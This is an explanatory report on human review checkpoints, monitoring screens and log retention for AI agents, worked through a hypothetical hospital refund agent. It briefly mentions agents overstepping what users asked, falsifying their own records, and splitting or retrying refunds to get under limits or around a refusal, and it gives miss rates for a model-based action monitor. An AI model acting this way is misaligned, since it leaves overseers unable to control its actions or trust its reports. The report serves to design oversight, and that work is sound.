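With approval before the action, the harness holds the agent's request, such as one for a refund, until a person agrees to it. With a delay for objections, the harness schedules the refund, notifies the reviewer and goes ahead after a set time, say four hours, unless she stops it. If the reviewer is in a meeting all afternoon, the refund waits under the first form but goes out under the second. In the other three forms, the agent acts at once, and a person later reviews every action, a random sample of them, or only those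 that set off an alert.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of securities regulators, includes a scale of human involvement in its toolkit for supervisors. IOSCO issued the non-binding toolkit on 25 May 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). A summary on Mondaq gives the scale's four levels. With a human in control, the system cannot act on its own output, and a person decides whether to use it. With a human in the loop, the system acts only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person disapproves, and with a human out of the loop, it acts without anyone's involvement.

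| Form of review | If nobody looks | IOSCO level | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The action waits | In the loop | Actions that are hard to undo |
| Delay for objections | The action goes ahead when the delay ends | On the loop | Actions that can wait a few hours |
| Review of all actions afterwards | The action stands | Out of the loop | Errors the hospital can reverse if it finds them soon |
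| Review of a random sample | The action stands | Out of the loop | Estimating how often the agent errs |
| Review on an alert | The action stands, unless the alert holds it | Out of the loop, or in the loop if the alert holds the action | Faults that somebody has anticipated |

None of the five corresponds to a human in control. The hospital would be at that level if its agent only drafted refunds and a clerk entered them at the bank. Many firms still work this way. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

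IOSCO's levels describe the moment of decision and leave out later checks, so a hospital that reads every refund the next morning is at the same level as one that never reads any. IOSCO also wants supervisors to ask whether a person would detect a problem and resolve it before harm arises. A next-morning check could do that for a refund that the bank can recall within a day, but not for an email sent to the wrong insurer.

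### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of high-risk AI systems, and Article 26 covers the organisations that use them. Both are among the postponed obligations.

Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not prescribe a form of review. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, as a rule, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

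Assessing whether patients qualify for publicly funded treatment is the hospital agent's task most likely to fall under these articles. Requiring human approval before each assessment takes effect would fit Article 14 well. Reviewing every assessment the next day might also be enough if the hospital could reverse a wrong one before the patient missed any treatment. Reviewing only a monthly sample would be harder to defend, because nobody would be able to override most of the assessments.

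Financial regulators have been more specific about agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards, suggested in its June draft that firms require human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above certain thresholds, as TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported. The final guidance of 15 October calls for clear, risk-based triggers for approval and describes more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses as critical, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

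The FSB also withdrew a suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. After checking a new clerk's work for three months, a supervisor has a fair idea of which mistakes the clerk will make and can reasonably check less. A good record is weaker grounds for reducing review of an agent, which may issue a thousand correct refunds and then do something strange with the next one because a scanned letter contained an unusual sentence.

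### Why irreversible actions need approval first

A human has to review any action the hospital can't undo before the agent takes it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that attention should concentrate before consequential and hard-to-reverse changes, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the user who delegated it. The paper says a checkpoint after a payment or a message "records consent too late".

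A delay for objections also comes before the action, but it depends on a reviewer noticing the request. If she says nothing for four hours, she may have read the request and agreed with it, or she may be off sick. The hospital could reduce this problem by requiring her to open the request before the four hours begin, but the delay would then be almost the same as requiring her approval.

Sampling gives almost no protection against a single catastrophe. Suppose a hospital's agent sends the whole patient database to an outside address once a year. If the hospital reviews a random 200 of each day's 2,000 high-risk actions, there is a 90% chance that nobody reviews that one. A larger sample would make a review more likely, but the reviewer would still see the action only after the data had gone.

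Alerts can work in time if they pause the action, but they only detect what somebody thought to look for. They also depend on the person who responds to them, as when OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June.

Public documents often don't make clear where an agent's checkpoints are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public artifacts about agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The agent's use of tools was clear in 40 of them and the monitoring traces it left in 37, but the placement of checkpoints was clear in only 6 and the independence of whoever validated the result in 4. The sample was hand-picked and favoured detailed documents, and undisclosed controls may exist, so these counts measure disclosure rather than practice. A hospital buying an agent still shouldn't assume that "human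 oversight" in a brochure means a person approves a payment before it is made. It should ask the supplier to demonstrate what happens when a reviewer refuses a refund.

### How large a sample

Reviewing a sample of reversible actions takes little effort and can show whether the agent is making mistakes. The hospital needs a larger sample to detect rarer faults.

Let *p* be the share of actions that are faulty. A randomly chosen action is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen actions are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the hospital wants to meet at least one fault with confidence *c*, this chance must be no greater than 1 − *c*. Taking natural logarithms and solving for *n* gives the smallest sample that will do:

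n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence and a fault rate of 1%, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, which rounds up to 299 reviews. A quick approximation at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the fault rate.

The formula assumes that a reviewer recognises every fault she is shown. If she recognises only a share *d* of them, she finds faults at a rate of *p* × *d*, which replaces *p* in the formula. The table shows the results for 95% confidence, assuming each review takes five minutes.

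| Fault rate | Share of faults reviewers catch | Reviews needed | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1% | Half | 598 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.1% | Half | 5,990 | 499 hours |

The formula also assumes that the population is large compared with the sample and that the sample is random. A sample of 2,995 can't be drawn from one day's 2,000 high-risk actions, but it is reasonable for a month's 60,000. If reviewers pick the refunds that are easiest to check, or if the sample always comes from Monday's work, the formula doesn't apply. The software should draw the sample after the agent has acted, so that neither the agent nor a dishonest employee can know in advance which actions will be reviewed.

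A review that finds no faults can still miss many. If reviewers check 299 of a month's 60,000 actions and find nothing wrong, the hospital can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 600 faulty actions that month. And if the agent's records are false, as some of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case were, reviewers who rely on them may catch none of the faults hidden by those records, however many actions they check.

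### What full review costs

Reviewing every high-risk action would take 167 hours a day, so the hospital would need at least 21 reviewers. Together they can review 252 actions an hour, and 250 arrive each hour if requests are spread evenly over an eight-hour day. With so little spare capacity, a burst of refunds on Monday morning could delay approvals for the rest of the day. If the agent works seven days a week and each reviewer works five shifts, the hospital needs 30 reviewers, before allowing for holidays or illness. Reviewing actions afterwards takes just as many hours, but the reviewers can do it whenever they have time.

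Published figures on the cost of human review are scarce. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion column by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites figures from the consultancy McKinsey for a banking customer-service agent. According to these figures, human oversight made up 70–75% of the agent's variable running costs, while tokens, roughly what the bank pays to run the model, made up 20–25%. Pan does not name the McKinsey publication or explain how McKinsey counted the costs, and he notes that the figures will differ across workflows. One agent at an unnamed bank is weak evidence for a general ratio. If the ratio were typical, though, halving the price of the model would cut variable costs by only about a tenth, while halving the amount of review would cut them by more than a third, giving organisations a strong reason to economise on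 reviewers.

The hospital can reduce review time by separating the actions it can reverse from those it can't. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 daily actions are hard to undo. Approving these in advance takes 25 hours of reviewer time a day. For the other 1,700, the hospital could review a random 100 a day afterwards, which takes a little over 8 hours. The total is about 33 hours, a fifth of the time full review would take. Over a month, the daily samples add up to 3,000 reviews. If 0.1% of the sampled actions are faulty and reviewers recognise the faults they see, that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This approach depends on the 1,700 actions really being reversible, which in practice means somebody has tried reversing one.

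### Whether reviewers catch faults

The calculations above treat a reviewer's catch rate as known. Experiments suggest it can be very low, particularly when the reviewer has already seen a machine's assessment.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and prompted them about events, while others watched the instruments unaided. The aid was highly reliable, but when it missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed the error.

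Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion, even when they can inspect the evidence directly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

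People also miss more faults when faults are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At a 1% fault rate, a hospital reviewer who checks 96 actions in a shift would come across about one faulty action.

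Approving a refund isn't the same as reading a mammogram, so none of these percentages can be carried over to the hospital. But the direction of the results is consistent, and the usual approval screen reproduces the conditions that made people do badly. The reviewer sees the agent's request, often with the agent's own explanation, and nearly every request is fine. According to the summary on Mondaq, IOSCO describes human oversight as widely considered effective but warns that overseers may rely too much on AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately.

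Evidence about agents in particular comes mainly from companies that sell them. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, and describes the fatigue that such prompts cause. The approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because attentive users would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an observational study of usage data, is more informative because it shows how people's habits change. New users let the coding agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, or in IOSCO's terms,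 from in the loop to on the loop. This may be sensible for an hour-long programming task whose changes can be undone, but a clerk responsible for hundreds of refunds can't watch them all this way. The data also don't show whether the interruptions prevented any harm.

Better checkpoint design can make human review more effective. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. An interruption therefore helps only if it makes the person think. The hospital could show the reviewer the patient's bill and have her type in the amount owed before she sees the amount the agent has requested, instead of giving her a button marked "approve". Any mismatch would then be obvious. This would slow each review, which is manageable for 300 actions a day but probably not for 2,000.

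### Screening actions before a person sees them

Software can narrow down what people have to review. The simplest screens compare two fields, such as the account in the refund request and the account in the patient's file. Kainan and Hershman propose putting checks of this kind at a gate. The gate calls in a person only when the organisation's policy requires it, and it doesn't count missing evidence as a pass. They point out that comparing fields can't settle some claims, such as whether a change to a program matches a requirement written in prose. For those, the screen is usually another language model.

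Anthropic's auto mode is a screen of the second kind. A model checks the coding agent's proposed actions and blocks those that appear to exceed what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

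Suppose, for illustration, that a screen did equally well on the hospital's refunds and other high-risk actions, and that 20 of the day's 2,000 were faulty. It would flag about 17 of the 20, along with 8 sound ones. Reviewing these 25 would take two hours instead of the 167 needed for all 2,000. About three faulty actions a day, or roughly a hundred a month, would pass without human review.

The hospital can look for faults the screen missed by sampling the actions that passed, but screening makes those faults rarer and so harder to find. Only about 0.17% of the passed actions would be faulty, so the hospital would need a random sample of more than 1,700 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. In the flight experiment, students missed events largely because they had come to expect the aid to point them out, and a reviewer who sees "no issues found" beside a refund may well relax in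 the same way. The hospital should therefore hide the screen's result from whoever reviews the sample. A person should still review all 300 irreversible actions, regardless of the screen's result.

The FCA has seen both good and bad uses of screening. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to identify customers who might need help from a person. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA also warned firms against relying too much on language models to spot such signs without proper testing.

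### What the FCA found in October 2026

Those two examples come from the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, which collects good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms test systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), it includes 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. One of the FCA's main findings on governance is that firms using AI safely generally define human oversight and escalation triggers clearly.

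National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms deployed AI tools before settling who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The FCA contrasts meaningful oversight with box-ticking. Other firms failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, and the FCA thinks many are still investing too little in governance, according to The Paypers. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says a firm should be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them.

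The FCA presents these as illustrations of common themes, so they show what goes wrong but not how often. They also show that a checkpoint can fail for reasons other than the reviewer's inattention. For example, a clerk who spots a bad refund but has nobody to send it to can do little more to stop it than a clerk who missed it.

### Testing a checkpoint

Pan, in The Business Times, suggests checking where human intervention catches material problems, where it changes what the agent does, and where it only adds delay. The hospital can get most of this evidence from its own approval records and some deliberate tests.

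The most direct test is to plant known faults among the real requests and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services do this with X-ray screening, where software inserts images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The hospital could create refunds to the wrong account or for the wrong amount, and have its software block them even if a reviewer approves them. The share of planted faults caught is an estimate of *d*, the catch rate in the sampling formula. The estimate is rough when the test is small. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, while catching 50 of 100 narrows the range to between 40% and 60%. The planted faults should also be as rare and as subtle as real ones, or the test will overstate the catch rate.

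The rejection rate is easier to collect but means little without the planted faults. Suppose reviewers reject 2 out of 2,000 requests in a day. If they catch nine in ten planted faults, the agent is probably making very few mistakes, but if they catch one in ten, it could be making about 20 a day. A rejection rate that falls over several months could come from a better agent or from tired staff. Rare rejections don't by themselves make a checkpoint useless. Pan notes that an organisation may still need one for audit or accountability, as long as it can say which risk the checkpoint controls.

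Time per item is a simple way to spot rushed reviews. At five minutes each, a reviewer can check 96 actions in an eight-hour shift. If the log shows that she approved 400, she spent an average of at most 72 seconds on each, and the hospital should find out what she left out. It should look at its busiest days separately, because a reviewer who is careful in a normal week may approve actions without checking them properly when the backlog doubles. The FCA expects firms to understand the controls they need both in real time and in stress situations, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

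Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, for higher-consequence uses, the framework highlights whether staff have enough information, enough authority and the practical ability to intervene. The framework sets no new requirements for banks, but the hospital could use the same three points to test its own review by asking a supervisor to refuse a planted refund. Her refusal should stop the payment even if her manager is waiting for the month's refunds to clear, and the agent shouldn't be able to retry the same sum in smaller amounts.

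## How long to keep the records

Reviewers will miss some bad refunds, and the hospital will hear about those later from a patient, an insurer or an auditor. Its staff can investigate only if the records still exist and somebody can find them. The retention period should therefore depend on how late a complaint can arrive and how long it takes to resolve.

### From purpose to period

For an internal investigation, the minimum is a simple sum:

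retention period ≥ time to notice the fault + time to investigate it

Suppose nearly all wrong refunds are discovered within nine months and an investigation takes up to three months (both figures are illustrative). The hospital then needs to keep the relevant records for 12 months. If it deleted them after six, it could still help a patient who complains in October about a refund due in August, but not one who notices the error the following April while doing her taxes.

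The hospital has to base its time to notice on the faults that were slow to surface. If it used the median, it would delete the records for half of its faults before anyone asked about them. A hospital that deletes records after six months may also conclude from its case files that faults always surface quickly, because without records its staff can complete few investigations of older faults. It should therefore count the complaints that arrive after deletion and note how old the fault is in each.

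Intrusions can take longer to discover than billing errors. Zain Haq, co-author of a legal summary of government guidance on logging, reports that organisations can take up to 18 months to identify a cyber incident and that default retention periods are often too short. An adviser at the American Hospital Association, quoted in AHA's *CISA releases guidance on best practices for event logging and cyberthreat detection*, suggests ideally keeping logs for a year, if storage allows. A hospital that kept logs for only a year and then discovered an 18-month-old intrusion would have lost the logs from the intrusion's first six months, including the record of how the attacker got in.

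The record also has to last until the legal deadline for bringing a claim for money, plus a few weeks for the papers to reach the hospital. The time allowed varies by country and type of claim, and in some cases it starts only when the victim discovers the harm. Under the US False Claims Act, which covers false bills to federal programmes such as Medicare, the government can generally sue for six years after the violation and in some cases for up to ten.

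The hospital may not need to keep everything for ten years. In a dispute over a five-year-old refund, it needs to show who requested the refund, how much was paid and to which account, who approved it and whether the bank confirmed it. The 5 kB structured record contains all of this. The full content, including every document the agent opened and its reasoning trace, mainly helps explain why the agent acted, which investigators usually need to know in the first year.

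Some claims will arrive without warning in year four, after the hospital has deleted the full content. The hospital can accept that for most refunds. But when a claim concerns an assessment of whether a patient qualifies for treatment, the parties will argue about the reasons, so the hospital should keep the full content of those assessments until the deadline for claims. Fifty assessments a day would take up less than 4 GB a year.

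### Legal minimums

Laws and standards set minimums for these periods, though some leave the choice open. Under ISO 27001, an international security standard, each organisation chooses a period based on its risks, legal duties and business needs, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *IT log and record retention requirements*.

The EU AI Act covers the logs that high-risk AI systems generate automatically. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to providers, and Article 26, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, applies to deployers such as the hospital. Both require logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. A supplier that advertises six months as compliant is therefore right only if six months also suits the system's purpose. On the figures above, 12 months would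 be appropriate for refunds, if the refund agent were a high-risk system.

Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can also override the six-month period. Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules instead keep the logs as part of their financial-services documentation. The AI Omnibus postponed the provider's basic duty along with the other high-risk obligations but did not remove it, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

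Both articles cover logs only "to the extent" that they are under the organisation's control. If the hospital rents its agent and the supplier holds the logs, the hospital may have no duty to keep them and no copy to provide if an insurer asks for one. The contract should specify which logs each party keeps and for how long, and let the hospital export the logs before the supplier deletes them.

US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, have much more detailed rules, with periods that depend on the kind of record. The eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* sets six years for some core records and three for others, including business communications and any approvals of them. Firms must keep both kinds easily accessible for the first two years. They must keep reports that check customer accounts for unusual activity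 for 18 months, and articles of incorporation for the life of the firm. The rule has no category for agent logs, but an agent's emails to customers would be business communications, so a firm would have to keep them for three years.

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, does not clearly say how long audit logs must be kept, although US hospitals often cite six years as the rule. Section 164.316 of its Security Rule requires organisations to keep written policies and procedures for six years, along with records of any action, activity or assessment that the rule says they must document. Section 164.312 requires a mechanism that records and examines activity in systems holding patient data, and section 164.308 requires regular review of records such as audit logs, but neither gives a retention period for the logs. The better reading is probably that a written report of the monthly log review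 must be kept for six years but the raw entries need not be, though a cautious lawyer could argue that the log is itself the record of a required activity.

A different part of HIPAA, section 164.528, indirectly affects how long to keep some log entries. It lets patients ask for a list of certain disclosures of their data over the previous six years. Disclosures for treatment, payment and healthcare operations are exempt, and these include most of what a claims agent sends to insurers. If the agent emails patient data to the wrong person, that disclosure is not exempt, so the hospital has to be able to list it for six years.

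| Rule | Records covered | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | Appropriate to the purpose, and at least six months |
| US broker-dealer rule | Business records, by type | Mostly six or three years; 18 months for unusual-activity reports |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Policies and required documentation | Six years; no stated period for raw audit logs |
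| Payment card standard (PCI DSS) | Audit logs of systems that handle card data | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available |
| California employment rules | Employers' records, including data from automated-decision systems | Four years |

Card companies impose PCI DSS by contract, so the hospital has to follow it if the agent handles card numbers. The California rules, in force since October 2025, would apply if the hospital used an agent to screen job applicants, but they don't cover refunds. Different parts of one hospital's records could easily fall under three of these rows.

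### A uniform rule for US agencies

The US government has tried setting one long retention period for almost every kind of log. The rule is in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum known as M-21-31. OMB issued it after the SolarWinds incident, in which attackers entered federal agencies through a supplier's software updates.

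M-21-31 ranked types of log by how useful they were for detecting threats, and rated each agency on four tiers. An agency at EL0 had not fully met even the most critical requirements. Agencies had one year to reach EL1 (basic), 18 months to reach EL2 (intermediate) and two years to reach EL3 (advanced). The ranking determined which logs an agency had to deal with first, but the agency had to keep nearly every type, whatever its rank, for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to use.

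Most agencies missed the deadlines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 23 of them. All 23 should have been at EL3 in August 2023, but only three were. Another three were at EL1 and 17 were at EL0. Seventeen agencies said they needed more storage, and 17 cited funding or resource constraints. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year, and said it would have to collect 70 terabytes a day. Storing that much for 30 months would take about 64 petabytes, 25 times what it was holding. Another agency estimated that compliance would take more than nine years without more funding for contractors.

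These results overstate how badly the agencies did, because the scoring was all or nothing. One agency had completed 98% of the requirements for EL1 and still counted as EL0. The results are also weak evidence about retention alone, because the tiers required more than retention, including central access to logs and automated analysis of user behaviour. Officials at two of the three successful agencies attributed their success to work begun before the memorandum. GAO called it essential for agencies to meet the tiers and did not conclude that the rule was too strict.

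The government also tried to reduce the cost. Microsoft and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) piloted a free logging service in 2024 and later extended it to all agencies, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). OMB eventually dropped the uniform period when *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. The new memorandum, M-26-14, says the old one improved basic capabilities, but that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" is neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

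The new minimum is six months in searchable form and 12 months in retrievable form. Analysts can use searchable data immediately, but retrievable data needs some preparation first, such as moving it out of an archive. Other record-keeping laws still apply.

M-26-14 is not entirely consistent about its six-month minimum, because an agency could meet every target with a deadline in the memorandum and still fall short. The Advanced level of its maturity model requires only three months of searchable logs. Agencies must reach that level within 320 days of the publication of CISA's technical guidance. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) dates that publication to 20 August 2026, which puts the deadline in July 2027. Only the highest level, Optimal, matches the six-month baseline, and it has no deadline.

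### Staged retention

M-21-31 required agencies to keep most logs for 30 months, but full packet capture, a complete copy of network traffic, for only 72 hours. A CISA spokesperson said in Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) that three days is enough to check whether an alert reflects malicious activity while limiting storage costs. The other logs would still help investigators after the packet capture was deleted.

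The hospital can do the same with its agent's records, keeping full content briefly, structured records longer, and the hashes and nightly checkpoints longest. The hashes are useful even after the hospital has deleted the records they were computed from. If an insurer produces its own copy of an agent's record in year eight, the hospital can check the copy against the hash in the chain and use the checkpoints to show that the record existed by a certain date.

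Moving records to cheaper storage is a separate decision from deleting them. CISA's guidance treats searchable, retrievable and immutable data as different storage choices, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. The hospital might keep a year of structured records searchable and archive the older ones. CISA also warns against keeping the only lasting copy of an event in an analytics platform, because the platform may lose detail when it processes incoming data. If the hospital kept only a dashboard line reading "refunds: $48,000" in place of six separate refunds, nobody could later see that the agent had split the sum to stay under the limit.

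### Legal holds

A legal hold suspends deletion of records that may be evidence. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when an organisation can reasonably anticipate litigation, which may be well before anyone sues. If the hospital loses electronic records after that point because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, a federal court can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. If the hospital destroys them to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the hospital. A court can also order a party to preserve records, as one did in the New York Times litigation against OpenAI.

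Say a patient's lawyer writes about the missing $12,000 in month ten, two months before the full content is due for deletion. The hospital should find every record with that claim number, and the sessions those records belong to, and place a hold on them so they aren't deleted. It should also keep the approval policy and the agent version in force at the time. The bank and the model's developer may hold evidence that the hospital doesn't, so it should write to ask both to keep it, since the developer may delete its copies sooner. The hospital should log who imposed the hold, what it covers, and who lifted it.

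The software has to be able to switch off deletion for a single claim. If the hospital can only switch it off for the whole system, one lawyer's letter will force it to keep every patient's data until the case ends, which may take years.

### Deleting from a log that nobody can edit

Hash chains complicate scheduled deletion. In the chain of three records described earlier, record 2 stores a7f3, the hash of record 1. Suppose record 1 also contained the full text of the scanned letter, and the hospital deleted that text after 12 months. Nobody could recompute a7f3 from what was left, so the check would fail just as it would if someone had changed the account number.

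The hospital should store the letter outside the chain and put the letter's hash in record 1. It can then delete the letter without affecting the chain. It should add a record of what it deleted, when and under which rule, so that an investigator can tell a scheduled deletion from a loss or a cover-up.

A hash can still reveal short, predictable content. If a record included the hash of an eight-digit patient number, a computer could quickly hash all 100 million possible numbers and find the match. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, if it keeps the random value with the content and deletes both together.

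Records are harder to delete from backups, especially on media that can't be rewritten. The usual solution is to encrypt each session's content with its own key before storing it. When the retention period ends, the hospital destroys the key, which makes every copy of that session unreadable at once, including those on tapes in a warehouse.

This works only if every copy of the key is gone, including backups. It doesn't erase unencrypted copies, such as a search index or a file exported for an investigation. If the hospital used one key for each month, it could not erase one patient's data without losing everyone else's from that month. The encrypted data still exists, so a future weakness in the encryption could expose it, and a data-protection regulator may not accept that the hospital has erased it.

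Key destruction also gives a dishonest employee a quick way to destroy evidence, because deleting one key makes every copy of a file useless. The Optimal level in M-26-14 requires two approvals before an agency retires logs, and the hospital should require the same for keys. If a record has a legal minimum retention period, the system should refuse to destroy its key before that period ends, no matter who asks. The US broker-dealer rule requires firms either to store records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or to keep an audit trail from which they can re-create a record that someone has altered or deleted.

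### The hospital's schedule

The table compares two designs for the claims agent, assuming records are kept for six years for claims and 12 months for investigations. The last column shows how much is in storage once the oldest records start to expire.

| Design | What the hospital keeps | Added per year | Kept for | Total in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full records of all calls | 7.3 TB | 6 years | 43.8 TB |
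| B | Structured records of all calls | 183 GB | 6 years | 1.1 TB |
| B | Full content of high-risk calls | 146 GB | 1 year | 146 GB |

Design B levels off at a little over 1.2 TB, about a thirty-fifth of design A. Keeping the ten calls before each high-risk action and the random 1% of ordinary calls in full for a year would add 1.5 TB, bringing the total to about 2.8 TB, still only a sixteenth of design A. The hashes of all 100,000 daily records take just over 2 GB a year, so the hospital can keep those for ten years or more. If it bills Medicare, it might also keep the structured records for ten years, which would take about 1.8 TB.

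The main objection to design A is still that it copies patient files. This objection grows with time, because after six years the log would hold about 219 million full records. Data-protection law, where it applies, also limits how long an organisation may keep personal data it no longer needs.

Design A is also likely to be harder to search, and a record nobody can find is little more useful than a deleted one. CISA warns that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless in an incident because its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps. Long retention can also make records harder to find. If the hospital replaces its billing software in year three and issues new claim numbers, a clerk who searches for a new number will find nothing, even though the old log is intact. The hospital should therefore keep the table that links old numbers to new ones for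 as long as it keeps the log.

The only reliable way to check a retention period is to try finding old records. Every few months, a hospital clerk who did not build the log should pick a handful of refunds, some from last month and some from several years ago, and look for the payment, the approval and, for refunds less than a year old, the letter behind each one. If she can't find an eleven-month-old letter within a day or two, the hospital needs better search, and keeping letters for longer won't help. If she finds everything but complaints keep arriving in month 14, the one-year period for letters is too short.

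## Whether the requirements can be capped

A hospital that logs every call, reviews hundreds of actions a day and keeps records for six years will eventually ask where its duties end. A cap is an upper limit on what others may require of the hospital or on what it may keep. People who call for caps on AI oversight may mean any of four things, and a good argument for one may not support the others. The examples below are illustrative.

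| What the cap limits | Example | Case for it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log records | No full content for ordinary calls | Fewer copies of patient files to protect | Nobody can recover content the log never held |
| How many actions people review | 100 reviews a day | Predictable cost, and less rushed reviewers | Faults continue for longer before anyone sees one |
| How long records last | Deletion after 12 months | Less old personal data to leak | Some faults surface after the evidence has gone |
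| What a state may demand beyond a national rule | One national list of log fields | The same system works in every state | If the national rule is weak, no state can repair it |

A cap on review is easier to undo than a cap on recording or retention. If the hospital finds that it set the review cap too low, it can add reviewers and go back through last month's records, but it can't review records it never made or has already deleted. Yet European law already sets upper limits on recording and retention.

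### Minimisation and storage limitation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what an organisation records about people and how long it keeps it, but sets no numerical limit on either. Article 5 requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose (data minimisation). It also allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). But Article 32 requires appropriate security, which is hard to provide without some monitoring. A breach of Article 5 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

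For the claims agent, whether the hospital can justify keeping an item depends on why it needs it. It needs the account number to trace a refund. It would struggle to justify keeping a patient's whole file because the agent once opened it to confirm an address. It could more easily justify keeping a scanned letter that led to a $12,000 payment until the time for complaints had passed. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed to establish or defend a legal claim, so a patient who is suing over a refund can't make the hospital delete the payment record during the case.

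The hospital also needs a legal basis for logging. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, says in comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on AI agent security that "legitimate interest" is the most relevant basis. European data-protection authorities recognise network security as such an interest, but expect the organisation to document a three-step balancing test beforehand. That basis suits a private hospital better than a public one, since public authorities can't rely on it for their official tasks. Health data also needs a justification under Article 9 of the GDPR.

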